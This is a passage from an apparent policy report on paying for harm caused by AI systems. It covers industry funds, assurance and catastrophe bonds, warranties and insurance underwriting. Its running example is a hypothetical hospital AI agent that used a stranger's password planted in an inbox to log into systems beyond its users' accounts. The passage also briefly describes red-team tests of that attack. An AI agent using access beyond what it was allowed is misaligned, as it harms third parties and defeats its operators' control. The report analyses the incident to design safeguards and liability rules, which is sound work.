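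This might seem to remove the reward for keeping records, but it doesn't when there are many contributors. A single developer that starts keeping good records reduces its expected liability by $140,000 a year. The fund's gap grows by the same amount, but the developer pays only a hundredth of the increase, or $1,400. With *n* equal contributors, good records are worth this much to a developer each year, before the cost of keeping them:

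$140,000 × (1 − 1/*n*)

The records are worth $112,000 with five contributors but nothing with only one, because a company that finances the whole fund pays for the accident whatever its records show. This matters at the frontier of AI, where only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A broader levy that included smaller developers or large business users would preserve more of the incentive, but some contributors would have little control over the risk.

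A levy also needs lasting political support. A tax on each barrel of oil supplied an average of 60% of the Oil Spill Fund's revenue in the years GAO studied. The tax had risen to 9 cents a barrel when it expired on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS. It had also lapsed from 1994 to 2006 and from 2018 to 2020, and Congress may bring it back (KPMG, 2026). The Fund held about $4.6 billion in September 2014, including roughly $1.3 billion in fines from Deepwater Horizon. Reserves like these can keep payments going for a while after a lapse, but a new AI fund would not have them.

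### No-fault schemes and an AI superfund

Governments could also pay victims with public money. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on vaccine-injury compensation programmes. Tran discusses it in connection with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision, with temporary exemptions from some laws. A company in a sandbox can follow all the rules and still hurt someone. It usually remains responsible for the harm, but Tran argues that compensation is often inadequate, slow and burdensome to obtain.

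Under a no-fault scheme, victims don't have to show that anyone was careless. But if the scheme does nothing more, the developer's safety records never affect what anyone pays. To give developers a reason to produce evidence, the scheme would also need a claim to recover the money from them, or a rule that only developers with an adequate safety case can take part.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions the use of public money to cover the risks of private technology. Vaccination protects the public, which helps explain why the state pays for the injuries it occasionally causes, but many uses of AI produce no clear public benefit. For accidents with identifiable victims and measurable losses, Tran thinks private insurance can pay people without first settling who was at fault in a long chain of companies. The hospital group is an identifiable victim, and its lost income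 can be measured. Private insurance may work less well where the victim's country has a weak insurance market, or where the developer and victim are subject to different laws.

Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, proposes that governments pay for the damage and then bill the industry. He bases the proposal on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which charges companies responsible for very large greenhouse gas emissions a share of what climate change costs the state. If AI led to more cyberattacks, the companies behind the AI models would pay part of what governments spent on recovery. Frazier would also charge large companies that adopt AI quickly for some of the resulting unemployment.

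Frazier admits it is a big assumption that cyberattacks can be traced to advances in AI. He thinks dividing the bill among developers may be easier than it sounds, because a few of them own the most popular models. But if a state divides the bill by popularity, a developer with strong safeguards could owe as much as a careless rival with the same number of users. An AI superfund would give developers a reason to produce evidence only if they could reduce their share by proving that their models had contributed less to the damage. Frazier also expects long lawsuits, including over whether a state can charge companies for conduct that was legal at the time.

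### Settlements that ignore the evidence

Most recovery claims would probably settle out of court, but that need not weaken the incentive to keep records. Suppose the developer has the burden of proof and a trial would cost each side $3 million. If the developer has good records, the fund would gain an average of $1 million from a trial, after its costs, while the developer would spend an average of $7 million. Any settlement between those figures is better for both sides than a trial. If the developer has no records, the range is $15 million to $21 million. If both cases settle halfway, at $4 million and $18 million, the developer with good records pays $14 million less, the same difference as at trial.

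The incentive disappears if the payer settles without looking at the evidence. A fund that accepted $8 million in every case would make good records worthless. A payer might settle this way for several reasons. Small claims may cost more to investigate than they return. No sensible insurer would spend $300,000 on experts to repeat the developer's tests if the patient's treatment cost $50,000. One insurer might cover both the hospital group and the developer, so it would gain nothing by moving money between them. A fund that can cover any shortfall with a levy also has less reason to press its claim.

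A legislature could let a fund combine its claims against the same developer, which would spread the cost of one investigation over many small payments. It could also require the fund to obtain the safety case and a forensic report before settling, and to publish the settlement amount and the reasons for it. Later claimants could then see which kinds of evidence had reduced the amount a developer paid. A rule like the American one that makes polluters pay the Fund's legal costs would also help, because it would make a strong claim worth pursuing even when proof is expensive.

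Delay can also make it harder to get the evidence needed to recover the money. A British motor insurer cannot bring its recovery claim until the amount it owes the victim is settled, and a serious injury can take years to value. By then, an AI developer might have replaced the model, and the engineers who approved its release might have left. Whoever pays the victim should therefore tell the developer at once to preserve the released model, its settings and the logs. This instruction could go in a notice like the one the American government sends after an oil spill.

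A developer that has paid victims and is waiting for a refund has a reason to preserve the evidence and settle the matter quickly. But a careful developer might go bankrupt before the refund arrives. A fund could reduce this risk by lending the developer part of the money while deciding the refund claim.

### When the developer cannot repay

The fund can recover no more than the developer can pay. If the developer in the hospital case has only $2 million and bears the burden of proof, the fund can expect to recover $400,000 if the developer has good records and $1.8 million if it has none. The group still gets its money, but good records are worth only a tenth as much to this developer as to a rich one, just as in an ordinary lawsuit. Money deposited before release would help with losses of this size, but it would not cover a catastrophe that costs more than any single company owns.

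In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that other frontier developers should pay whatever the responsible one cannot. He takes the idea from the associations that protect customers of failed insurance companies. Suppose a model causes $50 billion of damage and its developer can pay only $30 billion. The other developers would owe the remaining $20 billion, in proportion to the risk each poses. A developer that posed half of their combined risk would pay $10 billion, even though its own models had not caused the damage.

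The purpose is both to compensate victims and to make rivals watch each other. Friedman expects that developers would share tools for controlling AI systems, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and form joint insurance schemes that charge safer members less. He thinks such agreements would probably be allowed under competition law if they were genuinely meant to improve safety, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

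A developer may take more risks if its competitors share the cost. Friedman's simplest solution is to make competitors pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He also sees a case for helping earlier if bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or send valuable technology to a more reckless buyer. In that case, competitors' payments could be loans, so victims would be paid first and the responsible developer would repay its competitors over time.

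Friedman suggests estimating each developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures are relatively easy to check, but they mostly measure how big a developer is, so one with a thorough safety case would owe as much as a careless competitor of the same size. A better formula would also include audited evidence of safety. If an audit cut the developer's share in the example from 50% to 40%, the developer would save $2 billion in a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected saving is $2 million a year, which could pay for a fairly thorough audit.

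Such a discount would also give competitors a reason to examine the evidence, because their own shares would rise to make up the difference. They have the expertise to find weaknesses that an insurer or a judge might miss. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate those weaknesses and look for commercial secrets, so an independent auditor would probably have to handle the documents and rule on the objections.

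Shared liability begins only after a court finds the first developer liable. Friedman accepts that the threat would mean little if courts rarely did so. Victims would also have to wait for the judgment. To pay them sooner, a legislature would need to add a fund that compensated them immediately and later recovered the money from the responsible developer and, if necessary, its competitors.

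## What can bonds, guarantees and warranties require before release?

A court order against a developer is worth little if the developer has already spent its money, so a legislature can make the developer commit money before it releases its system. With an assurance bond, a company deposits or guarantees a sum, gets it back if it meets stated conditions and forfeits it if it doesn't. Victims can then collect even if the company has failed. The company also has to prove that it met the conditions before it can recover its money.

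A deposit also protects victims from the company's other creditors. When a polluter becomes insolvent, regulators often rank with the unsecured creditors, who are paid last, according to a presentation published by the Smart Prosperity Institute (2018).

### An idea from environmental economics

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed charging companies directly for the environmental damage they were known to cause. Each company would also deposit a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. The bond would earn interest in an escrow account, and the company would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the suspected damage had not occurred and would not occur. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for repairs and compensate anyone harmed.

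The bond depends on the worst case because nobody can calculate an average loss for something new. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, contrast car accidents, whose probability insurers know well, with the unknown probability that a newly synthesised chemical will cause cancer. Scientists may still be able to describe the worst plausible outcome. As research rules it out, the company gets part of its bond back, which gives it a reason to fund the research. A quasi-judicial body would settle disputes over refunds, with the burden of proof on the company.

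Assurance bonds suit AI in one respect. Perrings observes in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that when an activity has no precedent, the only information about its future effects comes from experiments done beforehand. The law professor Douglas Kysar recommended assurance bonds for nanotechnology on similar grounds, because its risks and benefits were both highly uncertain.

### Evidence from mines and a computer game

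Some American regulators require mining companies to post a bond, which they get back after restoring the land. Costanza and Cornwell report that some of these bonds were so small that companies found it cheaper to forfeit them than to do the restoration, but don't say how often this happened. If restoring a site costs $10 million and the bond is $4 million, a company that forfeits the bond saves $6 million, unless the regulator can pursue it for the rest. James Boyd, who reviewed American bonding rules more broadly, concludes that the rules need improvement but have significantly strengthened deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery.

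Mine restoration is also easier to verify than AI safety. An inspector can see whether a company has filled in a pit, but an AI developer would have to show that its system had not caused harm anywhere else.

*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) tested the idea with a computer game. Thirty-six people, including environmental officials, students and academics, played it 101 times. Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years and chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, the company paid an uncertain amount for environmental damage after it occurred. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond that the company paid in advance and recovered gradually if it polluted less than the worst case.

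Cornwell and Costanza found that players' companies produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit without the bond, after adjusting for an advantage built into the bond system. They call the results preliminary. Players always used the bond system second, so by then they had at least 20 simulated years of practice. The experiment suggests that a bond can make people more careful. It can't show whether they would gather better evidence, because the computer measured their waste perfectly and calculated the refunds.

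### A $20 million bond for the hospital agent

Suppose a regulator requires the developer in the hospital example to deposit $20 million for at least two years. The deposit earns 4% in escrow, while the developer could have earned 12% by investing the money in its own business. Holding the bond therefore costs 8% a year, or $1.6 million. (Costanza and Cornwell expected this difference to be minimal on average, which seems optimistic for a fast-growing AI company.)

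The regulator could release the money in stages:

| Earliest release | Amount | What the developer must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $5 million | The filter refuses borrowed passwords as well as forged requests | An outside firm's tests of the released version, including every failure |
| 12 months | $10 million | The agent has stayed inside its users' accounts | Complete logs, which an auditor has sampled and compared with customers' complaints |
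| 24 months | $5 million | Later versions are as well controlled, and no claims remain open | Repeat tests after each major change, and a register of claims |

A developer that meets every deadline pays $1.8 million in holding costs over the two years. One that can't prove anything pays $3.2 million, and another $1.6 million every year until it can. If the first test finds a fault and the repair takes three months, the delay costs only $100,000. The developer therefore has a good reason to look for faults early, although a victim might still use the failed test in court.

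A developer whose evidence releases the whole bond saves $1.6 million a year, even when nothing goes wrong. Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, good records would save it about $140,000 a year.

But the bond is an expensive way to compensate the hospital group. At a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, the expected loss is only $200,000 a year. If the developer could pay $20 million anyway, the bond is worth its cost only if the extra testing prevents enough harm.

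The true worst case could also be much larger. If the same fault disabled 50 hospital groups at once, the bond would have to be $1 billion and would cost $80 million a year to hold. A regulator might reasonably choose a smaller bond, but then it would have to let victims sue for the rest.

Under the model in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company that runs an AI agent within its authorised limits risks only its bond, but faces uncapped liability if the agent goes outside them. This gives the company a reason to define the limits and prove that the agent stayed within them. But other people bear any loss above the bond if the agent does unexpected damage while within its limits.

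### Paying someone else to guarantee the money

A developer doesn't necessarily have to set aside cash. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* (Mackie and Besco, 2020) lists several alternatives from the energy industry, including bank guarantees, a parent company's guarantee and a self-bond, which is backed by the operator's own finances. A self-bond would do little for victims if the developer went bankrupt, and a parent company's guarantee would fail if the parent went bankrupt.

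Builders often use a surety, a company that guarantees their performance for a fee. The Miller Act of 1935 requires contractors on American federal construction projects to provide performance bonds. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond, or $200,000 to $1 million on a $20 million bond. A surety that has to pay normally tries to recover the money from the contractor, so it acts more like a lender than an insurer and looks closely at the contractor before issuing the bond.

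A surety's review can produce evidence before work begins. According to the National Academies, sureties prefer to see detailed designs to assess the risks, and a contractor without such designs may struggle to get a bond for a project's full value. A surety for an AI agent might similarly ask for the safety case and test results.

A guarantee says much less about the developer if the guarantor doesn't check properly. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models a company that keeps a share *r* of the money at risk and passes the rest to an underwriter. The underwriter adds a markup *λ* to its price, and its audit discovers the company's true quality with probability *q*. The strength of the link between the company's quality and its costs is

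*r* + (1 + *λ*)(1 − *r*)*q*

The link between a developer's expected forfeitures and what it pays equals 1 when the developer keeps all the risk. Suppose a careless developer would then expect to forfeit $800,000 a year more than a careful one. If both keep 10% of the risk, the guarantor's markup is 20% and its audit works one time in five, the link falls to 0.316 and the careless developer pays about $253,000 more. If the audit works nine times in ten and the other terms stay the same, the difference rises to about $858,000. Customers who see that a developer has a guarantee therefore need to know how the guarantor checked the developer.

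### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could put up the money for disasters too large for a developer or an ordinary insurer. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose adapting them for AI. (Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market.)

The developer would issue the bond through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds investors' money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe (the trigger) occurred, the vehicle would use some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

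Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another 8% to 12% for taking a new and uncertain risk, which brings the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of the $100 billion catastrophe that Trout and colleagues consider.

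The coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would score each developer's safety practices using independent assessments. If the total coupon ranged from 10% to 14%, $100 million of cover would cost the safest developer $10 million a year and the riskiest $14 million. The $4 million difference could pay for a serious outside audit. To attract investors, developers would also have to publish risk measurements and accept third-party audits.

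The bonds' price would give the public only a rough signal of how dangerous investors thought a developer was. A 14% coupon could mean that investors expected to lose 2% and wanted six times that on top as a reward, or that they expected to lose 3.5% and wanted three times that on top. Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because an AI disaster would hurt their technology shares at the same time, or because they lacked historical data, a problem that AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes as the core difficulty.

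A catastrophe bond also assigns the burden of proof differently from an assurance bond. Investors get their money back unless someone can show that the trigger occurred. If it did, the investors lose the money, while the developer has already paid the coupon and may face only a higher price for its next bond. The evidence of safety has to come from the audits and disclosures needed to sell the bond.

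Catastrophe bonds for harm caused by AI models are still only a proposal. *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (ProgramBusiness, April 2026) reported that brokers and insurers were working with hedge funds and private capital firms on catastrophe bonds, but these would cover risks to data centres rather than harm caused by AI models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as the lack of an AI-specific measure that could trigger a payout.

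### Bonds for rogue behaviour

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026), an article in *Data & Policy*, applies the same structure to today's AI systems. The proposed bond would pay victims after "rogue behaviour", defined as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or materially misleading results. One example is a system that confidently gives wrong answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would define its own trigger for payment before selling the bond, because Papyshev and colleagues think no regulator could list every possible failure in advance.

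Their model explains how investors would set the price. Let *p* be the chance of a payout, as investors see it, and let *a* measure how much they dislike risk. A safe asset turns each dollar into *r* dollars, while the bond turns it into *R* dollars if there is no payout and nothing if there is. In a competitive market, investors must be equally satisfied with either:

1 − exp(−*ar*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−*aR*))

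Papyshev and colleagues don't estimate prices, but we can put invented numbers into the formula. If *a* is 1 and the safe asset earns 4%, investors want a return of 7.8% when they see a 2% chance of losing everything, and 14.1% when they see a 5% chance. If they see a chance above about 35%, no return would persuade them to buy.

In the model, a developer can also lower its costs by disclosing more. Investors who understand a system better see a narrower range of possible results, so they usually think a disaster is less likely. Suppose they expect the average result to be four units better than the trigger. On the model's probability curve, disclosure that cuts the spread from 1.5 to 1 lowers the chance they assign to a payout from 6.5% to 1.8%.

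But this calculation assumes that disclosure doesn't change investors' view of the average. If the documents also reveal a serious fault and lower that average to two units above the trigger, the chance of a payout rises to 11.9%. A developer with bad news would do better to withhold it, unless an auditor could find it.

A more serious problem is that the developer chooses the trigger. In the hospital case, the developer could promise a payout only if the agent switches off its permission filter. The agent never did that, so the victims would get nothing. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is too narrow, but their model implies that investors would accept a lower one, because a narrow trigger makes them less likely to lose their money. Investors might demand more if the wording were vague, since they couldn't tell when they would have to pay.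 Somebody who represents potential victims would still have to set a minimum for what the trigger covers.

The word "documented" is also a problem, because a developer that keeps few logs will have fewer documented departures from its policies, and one with vague policies will have less to depart from. The bond would reward good records only if its terms required the developer to keep them and made missing logs a reason to pay.

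### Warranties and performance guarantees

Some customers can already get a narrower kind of protection by contract. A warranty is a seller's promise that its product will meet a stated standard, with a remedy if it doesn't. *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) describes Armilla Guaranteed, a performance guarantee for companies that sell AI products. A group of reinsurers backs the guarantee, which pays if a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters and causes a financial loss. Under ordinary professional liability cover, the customer would usually have to sue the seller first.

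A guarantee like this needs a measurable standard. For example, a company selling an appointment chatbot might promise that it will handle 95% of requests correctly, and agree to pay the customer for losses if the figure falls below 90%, even if the company was careful. Somebody would have to test the chatbot before the sale to know whether the promise was reasonable, and keep measuring its performance afterwards so that the customer could check the claim.

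The promise covers only what is written in the contract, and generally protects only the people who signed it. In the hospital example, the agent's user might collect for a failed task, but the hospital group, the patient and the 50,000 people whose records the agent read were not customers. The guarantee also limits what the seller or its backers pay. One of Weldon's interviewees praises it for capping potential losses, which helps the company's directors but not someone whose loss exceeds the cap.

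Weldon gives no figures for premiums or claims paid and relies mainly on consultants and brokers, so his article can't show whether guarantees have made products safer. Companies that supply the underlying models also promise less than their customers might want. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* explains that they won't accept open-ended liability for every product that other businesses build on their models.

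### When does the money become due?

The people who write a bond's conditions can easily leave out the event that matters. In *Perar BV v General Surety and Guarantee* (1994), a British building contractor became insolvent, which most customers would consider the main reason to have a bond. The Court of Appeal held that insolvency was not a default under the building contract, so it did not trigger the bond. Building magazine describes a case five years later in which a housing association had rewritten its bond to avoid this problem but still lost its claim because of other terms.

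Similar disputes would arise with AI. If a bond paid for "unauthorised access", the developer could argue that the hospital's computers had accepted a genuine password. A better condition might be that the agent had used an account that its user had no permission to use.

Reti and Weil compare three kinds of trigger for payment. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, allows quick payment but may be a poor sign of real harm. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful. They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court decides whether to pay it out.

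Whoever checks the conditions needs to be independent of the developer and of any agency that would keep a forfeited bond, since that agency might be too strict. Papyshev and colleagues suggest having a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, barring auditors from selling consulting services to developers they audit, and having other experts review a random sample of the auditors' reports.

Some disputes over cause would remain, such as whether the agent or a hospital technician shut down the booking system. Under an assurance bond, the money would stay in escrow until the developer produced logs showing what its agent did. Under a catastrophe bond, the hospital group might have to find the evidence itself.

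### Small developers

A developer with $2 million can't deposit $20 million, and a surety would probably refuse to guarantee that amount. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) lists this lack of cash among the main limits on bonds, along with moral hazard and legal restrictions.

Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour larger companies, but argue that a company that can't afford to cover its potential damage shouldn't pass the cost to the public. This seems fair when the danger is real. But a worst-case estimate may be very uncertain, and a large developer might lobby for an excessive bond to keep out competitors.

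Lowering the bond for everyone can leave too little money to cover a loss. Large construction projects in America have needed such big bonds that some companies could not bid. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that some states responded by reducing the requirement from the full cost of a project to as little as a quarter or a third. Cutting the hospital agent's bond to a quarter would leave only $5 million for a $20 million loss.

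Costanza and Cornwell suggest that small companies could share the financial responsibility through an association, or switch to less dangerous activities that need smaller bonds. An AI developer could reduce the danger by limiting what its agent can do. If the agent could read a user's inbox but not log in to anything else, a regulator might accept a bond of $2 million instead of $20 million. The developer would first have to prove that the restriction worked.

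## What do insurers ask developers to prove, and does it reduce harm?

A developer that can't deposit $20 million may still be able to afford an insurance premium. The insurer would then have to pay if the agent left its accounts, so it has good reason to find out whether the restrictions on the agent work. It does this through underwriting, which means assessing a risk before deciding whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price.

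An insurer can ask a developer for safety evidence before an accident, when a court would not yet be involved, and charge more if the evidence is poor. Whether this prevents accidents depends on how well the insurer checks the evidence and whether the developer has to fix problems to get a lower premium.

### Application and testing

An insurance application usually starts with a questionnaire. For an AI agent, Trout and colleagues would ask whether it deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and how open-ended its tasks are. They would also ask who at the company manages AI risk and whether that person can explain the safeguards.

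Such a person should know the "rule of two", a safeguard that limits an agent to at most two of three powers: handling material from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes. The agent in the hospital example had all three because it read emails from other people, could see a password in the inbox, and could log in to other systems. An insurer that asked about this rule might have noticed the danger without running any tests.

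Applicants often answer insurers' questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe the system on only one day. An insurer can sometimes cancel a policy over a false answer, but the accident may already have happened. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use technical tests as well.

| Test | What the insurer learns | Example for the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
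| Benchmark | How the system compares with others on standard tasks | Its score on a public test of following instructions |
| Performance evaluation | How often it fails in normal use | How many of 10,000 ordinary bookings take it outside the user's accounts |
| Red teaming | How badly it fails when skilled people attack it | What it does with a stranger's password planted in the inbox |
| Chaos testing | Whether a fault in one part spreads to others | Whether other agents stop when one sends them false instructions |

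Insurers can use performance evaluations in place of their usual accident statistics, which are scarce for AI and go out of date quickly. Red teaming helps an insurer estimate the largest likely loss, but it can't set a firm upper limit because the testers may not think of the attack or accident that eventually happens.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells AI liability policies with limits of up to $50 million and ties them to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a company must reach set scores in standardised tests, which it repeats every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

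Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards on how each treats hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Standard | Publisher | What it asks about hallucinations | Sets test scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Specific safeguards, such as citations that users can check, and outside tests | Yes |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Recommended safeguards, all voluntary | No |
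| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | A general check for invalid outputs | No |
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Nothing specific; the company defines its own checks | No |

Cristian Trout, the comparison's lead author, works for AIUC, as he and his colleagues disclose. They also acknowledge that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and always changing. Companies must at least show how their agents perform to meet it, whereas they could follow the other three without reaching any particular score. The standard dates only from 2025, so there has been little time to learn whether certified companies suffer fewer losses.

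AIUC-1 also leaves out the companies that supply the underlying model. If the developer in the hospital example built the agent itself, an auditor could test the agent's permission filter. But if a small company built the agent on a larger developer's model, the audit would cover the small company's safeguards and not the larger developer's claims about the model.

### What the policy leaves out

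An exclusion removes a kind of loss from a policy, and the most important one for AI concerns faults in the underlying model. Insurers can usually pay for one customer's accident with other customers' premiums because most accidents happen separately. But three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses access online, so a fault in one model could cause thousands of customers to claim at once.

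For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. To apply this exclusion, someone has to work out whether the model or the product built on it caused the loss. An investigator might run the same request on the model alone, or check the data that the customer used to adapt it. If the customer kept no logs, the insurer may be unable to enforce the exclusion.

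The exclusion protects insurers from a disaster they can't afford, but an insurer that won't pay for the model's failures has little reason to spend money testing the developer's claims about it. Business customers may therefore have to give insurers much more evidence than the companies that train the models do.

### What proof does to the price

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per use and the number of uses. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin.

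Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $20 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $400,000 a year and adds 30% for its costs and profit, so it charges a $520,000 premium. If verified evidence shows that the chance is only 1%, the premium falls to $260,000.

Halving the premium on one such risk would save the developer $260,000 in a year, which is less than the $300,000 cost of the cheapest audit. Halving it on two would save $520,000, enough to pay for that audit. The more thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the developer would need the same discount on at least four risks to cover it in a year.

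Insurers may also offer smaller discounts than this. Cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. A 25% discount would save the developer $130,000, so it would need the savings from three risks of this size to pay for the cheapest audit.

The saving also depends on what other developers do. Suppose half of them have a 2% chance of the loss and half have a 1% chance, but the insurer can't tell which is which, so it charges everyone the average premium of $390,000. The first safe developer to prove its safety saves only $130,000. As more safe developers do the same, the insurer can infer that most of the rest are riskier, and their premium rises towards $520,000. Proof then saves a safe developer close to $260,000. If proof costs $200,000, nobody may want to go first, even though every safe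 developer would pay for it once the others had. An insurer could solve this by requiring the evidence from everyone.

If developers don't have to prove their safety claims, the safe ones might decide that $390,000 is too much and stop buying insurance. The insurer would then be left with the riskiest developers and have to raise its prices again, which economists call adverse selection.

A lower premium doesn't necessarily mean less harm. If the developer's risk was always 1%, the audit lowers its premium but prevents no accidents. If the developer had to repair the filter to pass the audit, the expected harm falls by $200,000 a year.

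### During the policy and after an accident

Insurance creates moral hazard, because an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. If the policy pays the whole $20 million and the developer lets its risk climb back from 1% to 2%, it may pay nothing extra until renewal. A deductible makes the developer pay the first part of any loss. With a $2 million deductible, the higher risk would cost it an extra $20,000 a year on average, only a tenth of the extra harm.

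The insurer therefore has to keep checking. Trout and colleagues suggest an audit in two rounds, with time in between to repair faults, followed by new tests every few months and a full audit every year. A company that didn't make the repairs would pay more for its cover or lose it.

They expect that insurers will eventually get some information directly from model developers, such as which version a customer uses, whether its content filter is on, and how often its agent moves money or changes other systems. This would be cheaper than sending auditors to thousands of small businesses. But it would mainly show whether the developer's customers were careful, and the developer might have commercial reasons not to share it.

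After an accident, a claims adjuster decides whether the policy covers it and how much to pay. In the hospital case, the adjuster would compare the agent's logs and settings with what the developer had told the insurer. The adjuster would also need to understand AI agents well enough to question the developer's account.

Insurers can limit the damage too. Cyber insurers give customers an emergency number and send pre-approved lawyers and technical experts. A similar team for AI could have isolated the hospital agent within hours, which might have made the two-day shutdown much shorter.

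### The market in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was through "silent cover", meaning ordinary policies that don't mention AI but might unintentionally cover its mistakes. Insurers hadn't priced this risk, so they had little reason to ask about it.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. A blanket exclusion gives a company no reason to prove anything, because it removes cover however careful the company is.

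Specialist firms sell some of this cover. Armilla, which started selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Testudo began writing policies that month, and HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a product for small businesses in March. The hospital group's $20 million loss would fit within the largest limits available, but Trout and colleagues think the biggest business users will need 10 to 100 times as much.

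Companies that train frontier models mostly rely on older kinds of insurance and on their own money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists professional liability insurance for technology companies, general liability insurance and cyber insurance among their relevant policies. Few of these mention AI. Brokers expected existing policies, including those held by the developers' customers, to cover most of the small AI losses seen so far, but the new exclusions could change that.

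A frontier developer would have to pay for most of a catastrophe itself, until it ran out of money. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake, however many people sue.

### Which AI risks do policies cover?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats, such as hallucination and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items, made up of 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 combinations, using public material available up to May 2026. They discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they couldn't settle them.

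| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| The product claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| The wording excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

These percentages don't mean that insurers would pay for half of all AI losses. The coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even if they hadn't seen the contract. They also accepted general phrases such as "AI agent failure" if these seemed to include the threat. This method favours products with broad descriptions. AIUC's policy got credit for 44 of the 55 threats, while Munich Re's more precise performance guarantee got credit for 12.

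The choice of products also affects the results. More than half of the items were AI products that exist to provide cover, so cover was unsurprisingly the most common position. The Insurance Services Office exclusion counts as one item, although any American insurer that uses the office's forms can adopt it. The coders recorded only three excluded threats for it because they read its wording narrowly.

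The study is more useful for comparing threats. Many products addressed copyright infringement and hallucination, but none claimed to cover staff using AI tools without permission. No product dealt clearly with agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which is close to the combination that the rule of two forbids. The study recommends redesigning such an agent before looking for insurance.

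The largest gap in coverage is for frontier developers. No public product covered the combined losses that many insurers would face if one widely used model failed.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurers have been trying to judge other companies' computer security for about three decades. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on this experience to argue that liability and insurance are limited in how far they can make AI safe. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about AI insurance, but much of the cyber evidence they report supports the sceptical view.

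Cyber insurers long kept their claims data to themselves and struggled to agree on basic security requirements. When cover is plentiful, an insurer that demands better security can lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think earlier pressure to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, might have reduced the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

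Insurance can also make crime more profitable. A criminal who locks a company's files may expect a larger ransom if an insurer will help pay it. This is worse than ordinary moral hazard because the insured company can't control how the criminal responds.

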